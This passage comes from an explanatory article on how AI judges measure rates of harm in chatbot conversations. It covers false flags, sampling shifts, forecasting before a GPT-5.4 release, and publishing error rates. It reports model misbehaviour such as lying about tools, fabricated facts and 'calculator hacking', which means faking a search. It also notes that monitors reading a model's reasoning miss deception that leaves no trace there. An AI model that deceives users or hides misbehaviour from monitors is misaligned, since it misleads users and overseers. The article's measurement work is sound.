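They describe these checks only for rises, since false flags push the rate of a rare harm upward. But a fall can be false too, for example when a new version of the judge misses more violations. If a company investigates only rises, it will correct only the errors that make its platform look worse.

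Changes in who is being measured can also create a trend. Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They rated conversations from the whole period with the same judge and prompts, so a change of judge can't explain the rise. But Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the comparison used conversations that users had sent as feedback. As Claude improved, fewer people may have complained about simple mistakes, leaving a larger share of emotional conversations. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

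### Testing a forecast with the same judge

Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's judge to forecast harm rates before a model's release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next answer. They then used the judge to check these answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compared the rates with the forecasts. They analysed about 1.3 million real conversations across four GPT-5 models.

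For 60 pairs of forecasts and measured rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
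| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The correlation between forecast and measured rates for GPT-5.4, calculated from the published rates for all 20 categories, is 0.88. It is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model gives a correlation of 0.87. The forecasts were more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average by the researchers' main measure. They were more useful when rates changed, correctly predicting the direction of 84% of changes of at least a factor of 1.5 across the three forecast releases.

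None of these comparisons tests whether the absolute rates are accurate. A false positive rate of 0.01% would add about 10 flags per 100,000 answers. GPT-5.4's measured rate was below 10 per 100,000 in five categories, so the judge's false positive rate must have been lower than 0.01% in those. In another five, the measured rate was between 10 and 20, so a false positive rate of 0.01% could account for more than half of it.

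If the new model never misbehaved and the judge's false positive rate, f, was the same before and after release, the forecast and the measured rate would both equal f. The forecast would look perfectly accurate even though every flag was false. If f differed between kinds of misbehaviour, the forecast and measured rates could also correlate perfectly across those kinds.

False flags can also hide a bad forecast if the judge makes them at the same rate in the simulation and after release. Suppose the true rate is 1 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 after release, and the judge catches every case but adds 20 false flags per 100,000 in both. The forecast is then 21 and the measured rate is 30. The forecast seems to be off by a factor of 1.4, but the true rates differ by a factor of 10.

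The forecast clearly failed for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the measured 35.2. Because the judge flagged so few simulated answers, its false positive rate on them can't have been much above 1.7 per 100,000. Either the model misbehaved far more after release, or the judge made more mistakes on real conversations. Williams and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT environment, which would explain a change in behaviour.

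The researchers acknowledge that "accurate measurements of model misbehavior require accurate graders." They reused judges that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but they give no error rates for them. For some categories, the judge also has to read the model's private reasoning. For example, it can identify a fabricated fact by finding reasoning in which the model indicates that the statement is false. If such indications stopped appearing in models' reasoning, the measured rate could fall even if their behaviour did not improve.

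Measured harm rates also depend on when the sample is taken. Williams and colleagues found that, for the earlier GPT-5 models, the typical variation from week to week was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks may explain part of the weekly variation. A difference in rates between two models measured in different weeks may therefore have little to do with the models.

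### Publishing the judge's errors with the rate

The next table lists how many labelled harmless items are needed to show that false flags make up less than a tenth of a published rate. It uses the rule of three and assumes a random sample in which the judge raises no false flags.

| Measurement | Flagged share | Harmless items needed | Published evidence on false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, suicide or self-injury | 2.4% | 1,200 | 5 false flags on 594 harmless conversations |
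| Claude, severe reality distortion | 0.076% | 39,000 | Agreement with one person on 50 conversations |
| ChatGPT messages, psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 300,000 | No error rate |
| GPT-5.4 answers, self-harm | 0.0037% | 810,000 | No error rate |

Companies could make these figures more informative by having people read a random sample of the flagged items and publishing the precision next to the rate. This doesn't require hundreds of thousands of labels. For severe reality distortion in Claude conversations, reading 200 of the roughly 1,140 flagged conversations would give the precision to within about seven percentage points. The precision would show what share of the flags are false, but not how much harm the judge missed.

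Privacy is a serious obstacle to such checks because flagged conversations can contain some of the most personal things people tell a chatbot. Akpinar and colleagues suggest testing detectors on synthetic or public conversations so that reviewers don't have to read live ones. Sharma and colleagues used conversations users had chosen to send as feedback. Both approaches protect users, but they test the judge on a different population of conversations from the one the published rate covers.

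Stamatis and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using data from users who had agreed to share it for research, both to measure the rate and to obtain human labels. They note that these users may differ from others, for example in their distress or their trust in the chatbot. Other companies could do the same and state that the rate describes only users who agreed to share their data.
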